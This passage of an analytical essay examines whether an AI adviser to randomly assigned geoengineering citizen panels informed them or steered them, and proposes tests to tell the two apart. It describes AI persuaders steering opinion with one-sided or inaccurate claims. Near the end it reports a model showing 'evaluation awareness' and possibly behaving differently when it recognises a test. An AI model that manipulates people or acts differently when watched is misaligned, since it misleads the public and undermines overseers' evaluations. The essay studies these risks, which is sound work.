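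In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002) and later in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan tried to separate the two for economists. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 Americans and 250 people with doctorates in economics were asked the same 37 questions. Many of the questions asked whether something, such as high taxes or foreign aid, was a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better.

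The two groups disagreed a lot, and still did in a later comparison of 19 questions. The Richmond Fed reports that the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the public's by an average of 35 percentage points.

Critics have suggested that economists believe what suits well-paid people with secure jobs, or that they share a free-market ideology. Caplan therefore estimated what the public would think with a doctorate in economics but with its own income, job security, ideology and other traits. With a single trait, the calculation would be

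$$\text{gap} = g + c\,(\bar{x}_E - \bar{x}_P),$$

where $\bar{x}_E$ and $\bar{x}_P$ are the average levels of the trait among economists and the public, $c$ is its effect on opinion, and $g$ is the part of the gap that it does not explain. Adding $g$ to the public's average gives the opinion of what Caplan calls the "Enlightened Public".

Self-interest and ideology together explained no more than 20% of the gap between economists and the public. Caplan attributes the rest to economists' greater knowledge. Some of the answers support him. Economists worried less than the public about high taxes, which one would not expect of free-market ideologues. The two groups disagreed most about foreign aid, which the public considered a serious drain on the economy, while economists knew it was a tiny part of the federal budget.

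The main objection is that Caplan never measured knowledge. He used a doctorate as a proxy, whereas Bartels used people's level of political information. The $g$ in the equation therefore includes everything else that economists have in common, such as assumptions they picked up from their teachers or whatever attracted them to economics. Caplan replies that some other bias is conceivable but unlikely, since the two main candidates failed to explain the gap. That seems too quick, because the survey had only two measures of ideology, and these would probably miss a tendency to care more about efficiency than about fairness. Some members of the public who said that executives' high pay holds back the economy may have meant that it's unfair.

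*Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* makes the smaller objection that if people are wrong mostly because they know little economics, their errors are correlated but shouldn't be called "bias". The distinction matters for correcting the errors, since information should reduce ignorance more easily than bias.

### Applying this to the panels

An organiser who judges the adviser by whether it brings panels closer to the experts may be misled. Suppose a survey of atmospheric scientists finds average support of 66 for field trials, and the assisted panels are at 64. The adviser may then seem to have given the panels the scientists' knowledge.

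But suppose also that 90% of the scientists trust research institutions to run a trial responsibly, compared with 50% of the unassisted members, and that such trust raises a person's support by 20 points. Of the 16 points between the scientists and the unassisted panels, trust accounts for

$$20 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 8.$$

Knowledge that has nothing to do with trust accounts for at most the other 8. With that knowledge but their own level of trust, the unassisted panels would be at 58 at most. If the adviser brought its panels to 64, it may have passed on some of the scientists' trust along with their facts.

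Even 58 is uncertain. If scientists trust the institutions because they know how well those institutions supervise research, some of the 8 points for trust should count as knowledge. But part of the 8 points for knowledge shouldn't count if scientists share an untested assumption about how the particles behave. The organiser needs to find out which of these is true before telling either set of panels that it is wrong.

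*Rating the Risks* suggests a way to check whether the adviser has changed what members count when they judge risk. The organiser could ask everyone how unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreadful a field trial seems. If both sets of panels give similar answers, but the answers affect support only in the unassisted panels, the assisted members have probably started to reason more like the 15 experts. They may have good reasons for this, but better knowledge of the particles is not one of them, because knowing how many people a hazard is likely to harm does not settle whether it matters that those people had no choice.

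Some of the adviser's factual claims also deserve more trust than others. Scientists can release particles, measure how they spread and correct their predictions. But nobody has had much practice at predicting whether a small trial will lead to full-scale geoengineering, and if a government bans the trial, nobody will see what it would have led to. The underwriters' experience suggests that on a question like this, the adviser's sources may be little better than the panel's own guesses.

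### How the panels differ from experts and the public

The geoengineering panels provide better evidence than the older studies in one respect, because the organiser assigned them by lot. People choose to become toxicologists or economists, and those who do may always have thought differently from everyone else. Caplan adjusted for income and ideology, but no such adjustment is needed to find out whether the adviser made a difference to the panels.

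But the assisted members are not experts. A toxicologist has spent years learning which studies to believe, while a panel member who spends a weekend with an AI adviser mostly has to rely on the adviser to judge them. Members may therefore reach an expert's conclusion without being able to tell when it no longer holds.

The older dispute is least helpful as a guide to shared errors. Experts are numerous and at least partly independent. They train in different places, work for different employers and can build reputations by proving one another wrong. Anyone who surveyed toxicologists could therefore see that they disagreed about animal studies, and a regulator could hear from both sides. If one AI model advises all twelve assisted panels, the panels can all make the same mistake, as the earlier calculation of noise showed. On a question that divides scientists evenly, the model might give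 every panel the same confident answer, and a survey of panel members would show no sign that scientists disagree.

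## Whether conclusions last once the AI is withdrawn

If good reasons moved the assisted panels to 64, then months later their members' answers should still be close to 64, even without the adviser there to repeat those reasons. If the adviser steered them, its influence might wear off once they go home. An organiser could check this by asking everyone the same question again, without having to decide which side was right.

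Psychology gives some support to the idea that conclusions may not last once the AI is withdrawn. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attitude changes tended not to last as long when people had not evaluated the message thoroughly. The paper's own experiments are among the few that followed people for long enough to test this.

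### What is left of persuasion after months

People in the UK rated one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

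The AI normally replied within a second, with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write equally short messages equally slowly, it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have come from quantity. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

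In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4.

This fits the idea that steered opinions fade, since every persuader argued for a fixed side. But people had little time to examine the AI's long, rapid messages, so if that idea is right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', though either figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

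### A chatbot that pushed moral ratings both ways

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. If someone's first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. The direction depended on the person's starting point and not on the merits of the case, so this was steering. About two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again:

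| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Both shifts were still there after two weeks. Ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the two-week follow-up, either for strictness (p > 0.999) or for leniency (p = 0.69), although Teng and colleagues infer from the larger standardised effect sizes that the effects strengthened. The lenient ratings fell by a further 0.17 points, but ratings after neutral conversations fell by the same amount.

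The sample was small and young, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle on average, so they are a poor check on this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. A study that randomly assigned the direction of the push would be more convincing.

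### When people keep an AI's mistakes

Moral ratings can't be checked against correct answers, so nobody can say for certain that Teng's participants ended up with worse ratings. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with right answers. Participants looked at images of made-up tissue samples and judged whether each came from a patient with a fictitious disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right about 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

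In the second experiment, the assisted participants misjudged 35% of these samples. When they continued without the AI, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% among people who had never had its help. They also extended the error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they classified in the AI's direction more often than the unassisted group did. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Most of those participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

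The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments do not show that such errors last for weeks. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a wrong rule or may have been slow to start paying attention again. In either case, withdrawing the AI did not immediately remove its influence. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people warned that the AI might be wrong copied fewer of its errors but still made more errors than people without an AI.

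### When considered opinions fade

America in One Room, a weekend deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019, had no AI adviser. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the participants again ten months later and averaged each person's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. The score had changed significantly over the weekend, but by the follow-up it had moved most of the way back, and the difference from the control group had disappeared.

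Fishkin and colleagues do not think this undermines the original result. A deliberative poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. This seems right, since a jury's verdict does not become unsound when the jurors forget the evidence.

An effect on voting intention did seem to last. A year after the event, participants who intended to vote favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had been no better at this right after the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening, but it is hard to tell how much of the 24-point difference it explains. By their estimate, the weekend's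 changes in policy opinion raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports a related result from a later poll on climate, in which software moderated the discussions. A year afterwards, people who considered climate more important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, but only if they had deliberated.

Opinions themselves sometimes last better. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform surveyed more than 500 participants three months after an online event. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions when they leave prison had risen from 50% to 65% and was 58% at the follow-up. Support for random audits of election results had risen from 57% to 64% and was still 64%. The follow-up lists only changes in policy opinions that were still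 significant after three months, so the typical change probably lasted less well.

### Four combinations

A conclusion can thus be sound or unsound, and either kind can last or fade:

| | Lasting | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Support for election audits, unchanged three months after deliberation | Opinions on the 26 polarized proposals, which had largely reverted after ten months |
| **Unsound** | Misjudged tissue samples, which people went on misjudging without the AI | Opinions after a conversation with an AI persuader, which kept 14% of the change |

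Some of these labels are open to dispute. Those in the top row rest on the assumption that deliberative polls change minds mainly for good reasons. An AI that argues for a fixed side may happen to give someone a good reason, so part of the change in the bottom right corner may have been sound.

Still, each combination could plausibly arise in the geoengineering panels. A member might learn that the trial releases very little material, support it for that reason, and forget the fact by the following spring. Another might remember the adviser's wrong figure for years because nobody corrects it.

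The rates at which effects fade do not separate good influences from bad ones either. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with an AI about how Republicans think. About a fifth of that effect remained a week later. The slanted account of social media that Velez and colleagues tested had kept more of its effect after three weeks:

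| Influence | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about how Republicans think | 1 week | 21% |
| Slanted account of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Deliberation on voting after prison | 3 months | 53% |
| Deliberation on 26 polarized proposals | 10 months | None detectable |
| AI persuader on UK policy | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on UK policy | 5–10 months | 5% |

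The studies measured different things, and the figure for voting after prison is not adjusted for changes in the control group, so small differences in the table mean little. But if persistence were a sign of soundness, the slanted account would have to be rated at least as highly as the deliberation on voting rights.

### Why a shrinking gap is hard to read

The gap between the panels can shrink for opposite reasons. Suppose it falls from 14 points to 4 within six months. The assisted members may have slipped from 64 to 54 while the unassisted members stayed at 50. That would look like the adviser's steering wearing off, though the members could also have forgotten what they learned. Or the assisted members may have stayed at 64 while the unassisted members rose to 60, because they had since read the facts the adviser gave the assisted panels. In that case, the assisted panels reached a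 similar view sooner. The organiser has to look at both averages, and should also survey people who attended neither kind of panel, in case the news has changed everyone's views.

Chance variation makes the follow-up even harder to interpret, because twelve panels a side are enough to detect the original 14-point gap but too few to measure how much of it remains. If the panels' averages vary as much at the follow-up as they did at the event, the gap will again have a standard error of about 4.1 points. If exactly half of the gap, 7 points, remained, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 15, which includes both a complete disappearance and no fading at all.

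Members can also ask a chatbot at home about geoengineering. If its answers lean the same way as the adviser's, their view may last because the influence continued.

### Asking members to defend their view unaided

A better test is whether members still have reasons for their view and can use them without help. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that an AI could produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable, and this test is a way to check for that learning.

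A few weeks after the event, the organiser would interview members of both sets of panels, who would have no adviser or notes. Each member would restate the main reasons for their rating and the best reason against it. An interviewer who does not know which kind of panel the member was on would then raise an objection that had not come up at the event. Finally, the member would apply their reasons to a new case.

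The new case is the most revealing part, because the organiser can choose it to test the reason the member gave. Suppose a member supports the trial because it releases too little material to affect the weather. The organiser then describes a trial that releases a thousand times as much. If the member's rating drops from 64 to 30, their support probably depends at least partly on that reason. If it drops only to 62, their support does not depend on the reason, even though they can repeat it.

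Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did something similar with fractions. Participants solved a series of problems, and some participants had an AI that could give the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, people who had used the AI solved 71% of these, and people who had never had it solved 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, but the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

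An adviser that gives a panel its conclusions may therefore leave members less able to apply them. But people who had asked for answers also skipped more of the final problems, so a member who does badly in the interview may have lost the habit of making an effort, rather than never having had a good reason for their conclusion.

AI help can also leave people better at arguing on their own. Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that asked people questions before a discussion rather than supplying arguments, and told anyone who wanted a fact to look it up. It improved the discussions even though it took no part in them. These discussions also scored higher than those among people who had reflected alone on similar questions, and the benefit was clearest in groups with both supporters and opponents. The discussions took place in the same session as the chatbot's questions, so it is unclear whether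 the benefit would last for weeks.

### Could an adviser teach people to pass?

The obvious objection is that fluency can be taught. Competitive debaters defend whichever side they are given, and an adviser could train panel members to do the same. Members could also invent reasons afterwards, which is easy when the reasons are obvious, as they were in the everyday dilemmas that Landes and colleagues used.

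Similar doubts apply to *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), in which an AI taught people about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Participants applied the idea to situations and came up with their own examples. They gained 0.19 points more than a control group on a seven-point questionnaire, and the advantage was the same two weeks later. They may well have become humbler, but they had also just learned what a humble person would say, and it is hard to distinguish the two with a questionnaire.

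The objection is strongest against asking members to restate their reasons, which they could do from memory. It is weaker against asking them to respond to unfamiliar counterarguments and new cases, provided someone independent of the adviser writes these after the event. An adviser could prepare members for them only by teaching how the considerations bear on one another. It is hard to say how the result of that training would differ from understanding, since people learn most of their good reasons from someone else.

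The interview cannot establish that the reasons are correct. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated the AI's mistake on samples they had never seen, so people can extend a wrong rule to new cases too. A member who has heard eight true points in favour of the trial and one against may also defend the trial very well. The interviewer therefore needs to bring up facts that the adviser left out, and the organiser needs to combine the interview with other tests.

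The interview can also be unfair to people who are right. Some members find it hard to put a moral conviction into words, and an interviewer might mistake education for good reasoning. Others may have sensibly relied on an adviser with a good record, much as patients rely on doctors whose diagnoses they could not defend. Scoring members on whether their ratings respond to the new cases, rather than on how well they speak, would help only the first group. Members who relied on an adviser may be right about the trial without being able to say what would change their minds.

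## Tests that separate the explanations

The organiser may never be able to tell what caused the gap from the records of the original 24 geoengineering panels. Changing one thing and seeing whether the result changes is usually more helpful. The organiser could run six such tests. Three need new panels, recruited and sorted by lot like the old ones, and three use members who have already taken part.

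The table shows what each explanation would predict if it accounted for all 14 points of the gap. If the gap was noise, the adviser makes no difference, and the best guess for any new panel is 57, the average of all 24 old panels.

| Test | Information | Steering | Noise | Error on the unassisted side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different model | New assisted panels finish near 64 | They finish wherever the new model leans | Near 57 | Near 64 |
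| Give each panel two advisers that argue opposite sides | Near 64 | Near 50, as the slants cancel | Near 57 | Near 64 |
| Give unassisted panels the adviser's facts in a checked booklet | Near 64 | Near 50 | Near 57 | Near 64 if the error was a false belief, near 50 if it came from the discussion |
| Have the two sides exchange written reasons | Unassisted members move up | Assisted members move down | Both move towards the middle, or neither moves | Unassisted members move up |
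| Tell assisted members how the organiser instructed the adviser | They keep their ratings | Many lower their ratings | They keep their ratings | They keep their ratings |
| Ask questions with known answers | Assisted panels do better, whichever side the answer favours | They do better only when the answer favours the adviser's side | No consistent difference | Unassisted panels do worse than people who only read the briefing |

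The information explanation and the explanation that the unassisted panels made errors predict nearly the same results, because under both, the assisted panels had good reason to finish higher. Only the booklet and the known answers can distinguish the two, with some help from the plot of shifts against starting views.

A result near 57 is ambiguous because panels with the booklet would finish there if the gap was luck or if information and steering had contributed 7 points each. The organiser should therefore rerun the original two conditions alongside any new one. Unlike a gap with real causes, a gap that was luck will mostly disappear in the rerun.

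### A different model

The facts about the particles don't depend on which model reports them, so if the adviser informed its panels, new panels advised by another competent model should reach much the same conclusions.

But that result would be only weak evidence for the information explanation, because models from different companies tend to share a slant. Disagreement would be more informative. If panels with one model finish at 64 and panels with another at 48, facts alone cannot explain both results unless one model has much less knowledge than the other.

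Models also differ in how much they write. In a smaller study of 68 groups, Parisi and colleagues gave three models the same short instructions for running a five-minute discussion. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote about 226 words per discussion and GPT-5 mini about 579, while the three human members together wrote between 100 and 122. If two models lead panels to different conclusions, the cause could be the amount of text rather than its slant, so the organiser should limit the number and length of messages.

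Asking members what they think of each model can't replace running the panels. Participants in *DeliberationBench* found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these measures, yet the two models changed participants' opinions by about the same amount.

### Two advisers on opposite sides

The organiser could give each new panel two copies of the same model, one instructed to argue for the trial and the other against it. Each copy can point out what the other leaves out. If they are evenly matched, their slants should roughly cancel, and any remaining movement should reflect the reasons.

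Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this on fact-checked claims about Covid-19, such as how well cloth masks work. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a series of claims true or false before and after three rounds of text discussion with GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a side picked at random.

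| Adviser | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two, on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One, arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One, arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The last two rows combine the researchers' separate figures for people who already agreed with the adviser and people who did not. A single adviser raised accuracy by 22 points when it was right and lowered it by 23.5 when it was wrong. On average, then, its influence hardly depended on which side had the better reasons, as we would expect from steering. With two advisers, people's answers shifted less, but the shift was towards the truth.

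The advantage of two advisers over one was clear among people with mainstream views but not statistically significant among sceptics. The claims were also purely factual, and two advisers might not help as much with a question such as who has the right to experiment on the atmosphere.

The method depends on the two sides being evenly matched, and they may not be. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such a mismatch, though its judges were language models and it describes its measure of a model's prior beliefs as relatively weak. Suppose the model raises panels' support by 16 points when it argues for the trial but lowers it by only 10 when it argues against. If the effects simply add up, panels that hear both sides will finish 6 points too high, and the organiser will mistake those points for the effect of information.

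Rhetoric can also sway verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias in human judgement, by adding jargon, logical fallacies or length, or by anchoring readers on an early claim. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and chose who was guilty. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

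This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. No single technique had a significant effect on its own. But a small cash bonus for correct answers and an opponent arguing the other side did not fully protect the readers.

### The adviser's facts without the adviser

To test whether the facts alone were enough to move the panels, the organiser can list every relevant factual claim the adviser made in the transcripts and ask people with no stake in the result to check each one. New unassisted panels then receive the true claims in a second booklet. If they finish near 64, the facts were enough. If they stay near 50, something else about the adviser moved the original panels.

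If the adviser's selection of facts was one-sided, a booklet that repeated it would steer its readers too, and the checkers' approval would make it more convincing. One solution is to print two versions, a short one with only the adviser's true claims and a full one that adds whatever the checkers think is missing.

Suppose panels with the short booklet finish at 62 and panels with the full one at 55. A fair selection of true facts would then account for about 5 of the 14 points, and the one-sided selection for another 7. The last 2 would come from false claims, slanted wording or the way the adviser ran the discussion. These estimates would be rough, because each comparison of twelve panels with twelve others has a standard error of about 4 points. Testing both booklets would require 288 more people.

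Panels that stay near 50 may not have absorbed the booklet, so the organiser should give everyone the same quiz. Their low rating counts against the information explanation only if they knew about as much as the assisted panels did.

A rise can also come from correcting an error. If the booklet produces the rise only when it includes the page that refutes the rumour about poisoned rain, the unassisted panels were mistaken on that one point, and the assisted panels may not have been better informed in general.

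### Exchanging reasons

The organiser could also ask members of the original panels to write down their reasons without the adviser's help, then send each side's reasons to the other. If the assisted members learned something important, their reasons should persuade some of the unassisted members. If the adviser steered the assisted members by playing down objections, the assisted members should instead change their minds when they read those objections in full.

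Both sets of reasons should be about the same length, because much of the AI's advantage over the elite debaters came from the quantity of text. The organiser should also hide the ratings and which side had an AI, because members may otherwise respond to the size of the disagreement or to their opinion of AI.

John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) for deciding which of two pleasures is better in quality. He would consult people who have experienced both, and if all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable. He discounts a fool's disagreement because fools "only know their own side of the question". Before the exchange, each set of panels also knows only its own side. Afterwards everyone has heard both, and if most people move in the same direction, that is better evidence than either of the original averages.

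The standard objection to Mill is that experience of one side may spoil someone's judgement of the other. A person who has spent decades reading philosophy, for example, may no longer be able to enjoy simple pleasures as the fool does. Mill anticipated part of this objection, admitting that many people who have known the higher pleasures later sink into the lower ones. He replied that they have lost the capacity for the higher kind and so are no longer competent judges. This saves his test, but it means that anyone who gives the wrong answer can be ruled out as incompetent. An organiser could do the same by dismissing assisted members who don't change their views as captives of the adviser, or unassisted members who don't change theirs as closed-minded.

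The objection partly applies to the panels. An assisted member reads the sceptics' reasons after a whole weekend with the adviser, and Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's mistakes after they lost access to it. Unassisted members may also have grown attached to their own conclusion.

The organiser can measure the effect of reading order by recruiting people who were on neither kind of panel and having them read both sets of reasons, half of them starting with the assisted panels' reasons. If that half finishes at 62 and the other half at 54, what people read first affects how they judge the rest. If both halves finish near 61, the order hardly matters, and the result favours the assisted panels. These readers are less biased than the original members, but also less like Mill's judges, since they know both sides only from a few pages of text.

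### Telling members about the instructions

Members can judge whether the adviser's influence was acceptable if they know how it worked. The organiser would show assisted members the adviser's full instructions and ask whether they still stand by their ratings. If the instructions told the adviser to help members overcome unfounded fears, a member who supports the trial because of a fact they have checked would have little reason to change their mind, but one who came away with a general sense that the objections were weak would have more reason to reconsider.

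The adviser's instructions may look harmless even when the adviser did steer. In the larger study by Parisi and colleagues, both facilitators were told to be neutral and not to introduce ideas, and the summarising one was also told not to suggest how to split the money. A participant who read those instructions would have found nothing to object to, but both facilitators still shifted money away from one of the charities. So the organiser should also tell members what the adviser did, for instance that it gave eight points in favour of the trial and one against.

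Members can overreact, like the judge who distrusted a perfect test, or stand by a rating out of pride. To help with both problems, the organiser can tell unassisted members who wrote their briefing booklet and on what instructions, and then see whether assisted members change their ratings more.

### Questions with known answers

For the remaining test, the organiser needs facts that neither the members nor the adviser can look up, such as unpublished measurements from an earlier release of particles. Each panel predicts what the measurements showed. The adviser can help only by reasoning well from public knowledge.

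Half of the questions should have answers that favour the trial, and half should have answers that count against it. With ten of each, panels whose adviser informed them might get 8 right in each half, while panels whose adviser steered them towards the trial might get 9 right where the answer favours it and only 4 where it doesn't. Their total of 13 could still beat an unassisted score of 12, so an organiser who looked only at totals might conclude that the adviser had helped. Totals were also misleading in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where sessions with a single adviser barely changed overall accuracy (from 61.4% to 60.0%) because large shifts towards and away from the truth cancelled out.

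People who read the briefing but do not discuss it should answer the questions too. If the unassisted panels do worse than these readers, their discussions probably misled them.

Nobody can write such questions about values. An adviser could be entirely accurate about particles and still slant the discussion of who should consent to a trial. Good results on this test should therefore reassure the organiser only about the part of the gap that comes from factual beliefs.

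### Combining the results

No single test is decisive, but several together can give stronger evidence. To combine them using Bayes' theorem, the organiser starts with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them by how many times as likely each result is under the first explanation as under the second.

Suppose the organiser begins with even odds that the gap is mainly due to information or mainly due to steering. The organiser expects panels with the full booklet to finish near 64 with probability 0.8 if information is responsible and 0.3 if steering is. The 0.3 allows for checkers who share the adviser's slant. In the exchange, the organiser expects unassisted members to move towards the assisted ones with probability 0.7 on information and 0.3 on steering, since slanted reasons persuade people too. All four probabilities are invented. If both results occur and are independent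 on each explanation, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 6.2 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of 86% for information. The other possible outcomes are less favourable:

| Booklet panels finish near 64 | Unassisted members move | Odds for information | Probability of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |
| Yes | No | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
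| No | Yes | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| No | No | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |

Mixed results barely change the organiser's view of which explanation is right. The organiser should write down the four probabilities before running the tests, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was to be expected. Better still, the organiser could estimate the probabilities by running the same tests on deliberately slanted advisers and counting how often the tests fail to detect the slant.

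The 86% also depends on there being only two explanations. Suppose a third, error on the unassisted side, starts out as likely as the other two and predicts both results as strongly as information does. After both results, information and unassisted error each have a probability of about 46%, and steering has about 7%. The tests would make steering unlikely without showing that the assisted panels were better informed in general.

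### Why the tests can fail together

The calculation multiplies the two results as if they were independent, but they may not be. A well-written but misleading argument from the adviser could get past the checkers into the booklet and also appear in the assisted members' reasons. If steering can fool the booklet test, it is then more likely to fool the exchange test as well. Suppose that, once the booklet panels have finished near 64, the chance that unassisted members move is 0.6 on steering and 0.75 on information. The odds become

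$$\frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.75}{0.6} \approx 3.3 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 77%. If the exchange merely repeated the booklet test, it would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 73%. The organiser gains more from tests that fail for different reasons. Known answers and an exchange of reasons make a better pair than the booklet and the exchange, because a persuasive argument cannot change what the measurements showed.

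A bias that models share causes the same problem. If the replacement model, the opposed advisers and the software that helps the checkers all have it, three reassuring results may provide little more evidence than one would. Human checkers and unpublished measurements are expensive, but they don't depend on another model.

The adviser may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such an adviser might answer carefully when given a list of twenty questions about unpublished measurements, but return to its usual slant when a member casually asks whether the trial is safe. The organiser can make the test harder to recognise by having members ask the questions one at a time during the discussion.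 The booklet, the exchange and the disclosure are less vulnerable if the organiser does not announce them beforehand, because they examine what the adviser has already told real panels.

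## What each side should believe on learning that the other disagrees

Suppose that before the tests are finished, the organiser tells everyone that the other side reached a different conclusion, but not why. Even assisted members who have already been through the arguments then have some reason to think they may have made a mistake, because 144 people from the same lottery read the same booklet and ended up 14 points lower on average. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence.

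### The case for moving towards the other side

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill of $71.20. Each adds a 20% tip in their head and rounds the share up to the nearest dollar. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have always been equally good at this, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely, even the friend who correctly got $43. This is the *conciliatory view*, which holds that people with good reason to think each other equally reliable should move substantially towards each other's views when they disagree.

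Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving a peer's judgment the same weight as one's own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of close horse races without learning the official results. At first, they consider themselves equally good judges. If one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, because all she has learned is that they disagree.

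Under Elga's rule, a person who disagrees with someone should ask how likely they would have thought it, before considering the question, that they would be right if the two of them disagreed in these circumstances. This doesn't always lead to a halfway compromise. If one friend can't think straight in the heat and the two disagree on a very hot day, the other may be 80% confident of being right.

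Suppose each set of panels treats its average rating as an estimate of how much support the trial deserves. If each considers the other as reliable as itself, both should move to 57. This reasoning applies only roughly, because a rating also reflects what people care about.

### Does the original evidence still count?

On the *steadfast view*, a person can reasonably keep their opinion after learning that an equally reliable person disagrees. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects to splitting the difference, where both people move to the midpoint between their opinions, though he doesn't go as far as the steadfast view. Suppose the evidence justifies 20% confidence in some claim. One person reads it correctly and is 20% confident, while another misreads it and is 80% confident. If both move to 50%, the person who was right has to move as far as the person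 who was wrong, and the original evidence no longer affects what they should believe. Kelly thinks the result is even worse when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% and they start at 70% and 90%, both would move to 80% and count as reasonable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly used to hold that whoever judged the evidence correctly need not change their belief at all. He now thinks both the evidence and other people's opinions count. In one of his examples, a mathematician has a sound proof, and all of the mathematician's colleagues independently examine it and reject it. The colleagues are mistaken, but the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain.

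On Kelly's view, if what everyone on the geoengineering panels knows justifies a rating of 50, both sides should finish between 50 and 57. If it justifies 64, both should finish between 57 and 64. Members don't know which rating is justified, so Kelly's view is harder to follow than Elga's. Kelly accepts that people often can't tell whether they have judged the evidence well, though he thinks they have some ability to do so.

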